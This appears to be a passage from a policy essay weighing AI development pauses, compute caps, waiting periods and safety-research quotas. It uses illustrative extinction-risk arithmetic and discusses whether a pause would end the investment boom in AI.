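Delay and safety research multiply each other's effects. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause leaves a 40% risk with the usual safety effort, but only 15% if safety research also gets the compute from capability research. A cap should therefore come with a minimum share for safety research, even though auditors will sometimes struggle to decide what qualifies.

Verified disclosure has almost no effect on its own, but it makes caps, waiting periods and international limits enforceable. A tripwire needs a brake to trigger, and there must be a rule for releasing that brake, which a tripwire can also provide. A cap and a waiting period work well together because the cap has the larger effect at first and the waiting period has the larger effect later.

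In other combinations, the measures mostly duplicate each other. Minimum shares for customers and safety already limit capability research to whatever is left, so a separate cap adds little. A full pause makes a waiting period unnecessary until the pause ends. Mandatory insurance and a government fee based on risk both charge companies for the same danger, so a careful company could pay twice unless each takes the other into account.

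One measure can make another less valuable even if they work in completely different ways. Suppose the risk of extinction is 2% and a year's delay would remove a tenth of it. That reduction of 0.2 percentage points is well above the 0.075 needed to justify the delay if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths. If better defences, security and safety research first reduce the risk to 0.5%, the same delay removes only 0.05 points, which is too little to justify it. Governments should therefore start with the least burdensome measures and repeat the calculation before adding a more burdensome one. Measures that take years to prepare, such as verification equipment, are an exception because it may be impossible to add them later.

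### Whether a pause would end the boom

The most serious economic argument against delay is that a short pause could turn into a very long one. wolajacy fears that a pause would scare off investors, and thinks progress looks exponential only because spending has risen so quickly. Without the spending boom, wolajacy argues, AI would enter a "winter" in which progress came only from slow improvements in chips.

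As a rough illustration, suppose compute doubles every six months during the boom but only every two years without it. If a one-year pause ended the boom, growth that would have taken three years would take 12, a delay of nine years. If the pause has a 30% chance of ending the boom, the expected delay is 3.4 years instead of one. The reduction in extinction risk needed to break even rises from 0.075 to about 0.26 percentage points, or from 0.75 to about 2.6 if AI would prevent all deaths. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% would then find it hard to justify a pause, while someone who puts it at 20% might still want one.

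This objection applies to Gan's results, because both of Gan's papers assume that compute keeps growing whatever the company does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same model and makes the same assumption. In this model, a company that waits a year can catch up cheaply only because investors keep buying chips while its capability research is idle.

Grace replies that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. That is a good reason to expect AI to return eventually, but a weaker reason to expect it to return within a decade, because investors who have lost money on an idea can avoid it for years without forgetting it. Contracts provide some protection in the short term. According to Gan, one leading company buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, so a pause of a few months would not immediately stop the growth in chips.

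A slowdown need not cut off revenue. Under a compute cap, a company can sell more of its existing services while it does less capability research. In Irving's version of a pause, staff move to products as well as to alignment. Investors might still value the company less, since much of its share price depends on future models, but it would still have customers and income. A ban on running AI systems at all would damage the company far more.

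Accidents can frighten investors too. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up the idea that restraint can help progress as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This is plausible if careful work prevents a disaster that would lead to a panicked ban.

The fear of a winter also conflicts with the fear of an intelligence explosion. If progress depends almost entirely on spending, AI systems can't speed it up much by improving their own software, and an explosion is unlikely. If they can speed it up that way, progress should restart quickly on the chips companies already own, even without a boom. A pause is therefore most likely to cause a long winter when it was least needed. Both fears can still be justified if AI systems' improvements to their own software speed up progress substantially only when compute grows quickly, which the evidence on bottlenecks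 doesn't rule out.

The remaining disagreement is about timing. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Incomplete rules could also create paperwork without improving safety, or exempt military projects and push AI research into them. *AI pause the case for ASAP* answers that nobody can stop at the exact moment it becomes important, because stopping takes time, and that one successful pause would make another more likely. OpenAI's two halts in 2026 give this reply some support, but a year-long pause with no visible accident would test the patience of investors and the public much more. Anyone worried about losing the support of either group has good reason to prefer a cap that starts mild and tightens under published conditions, because investors can plan for it and officials can loosen it without restarting an industry.
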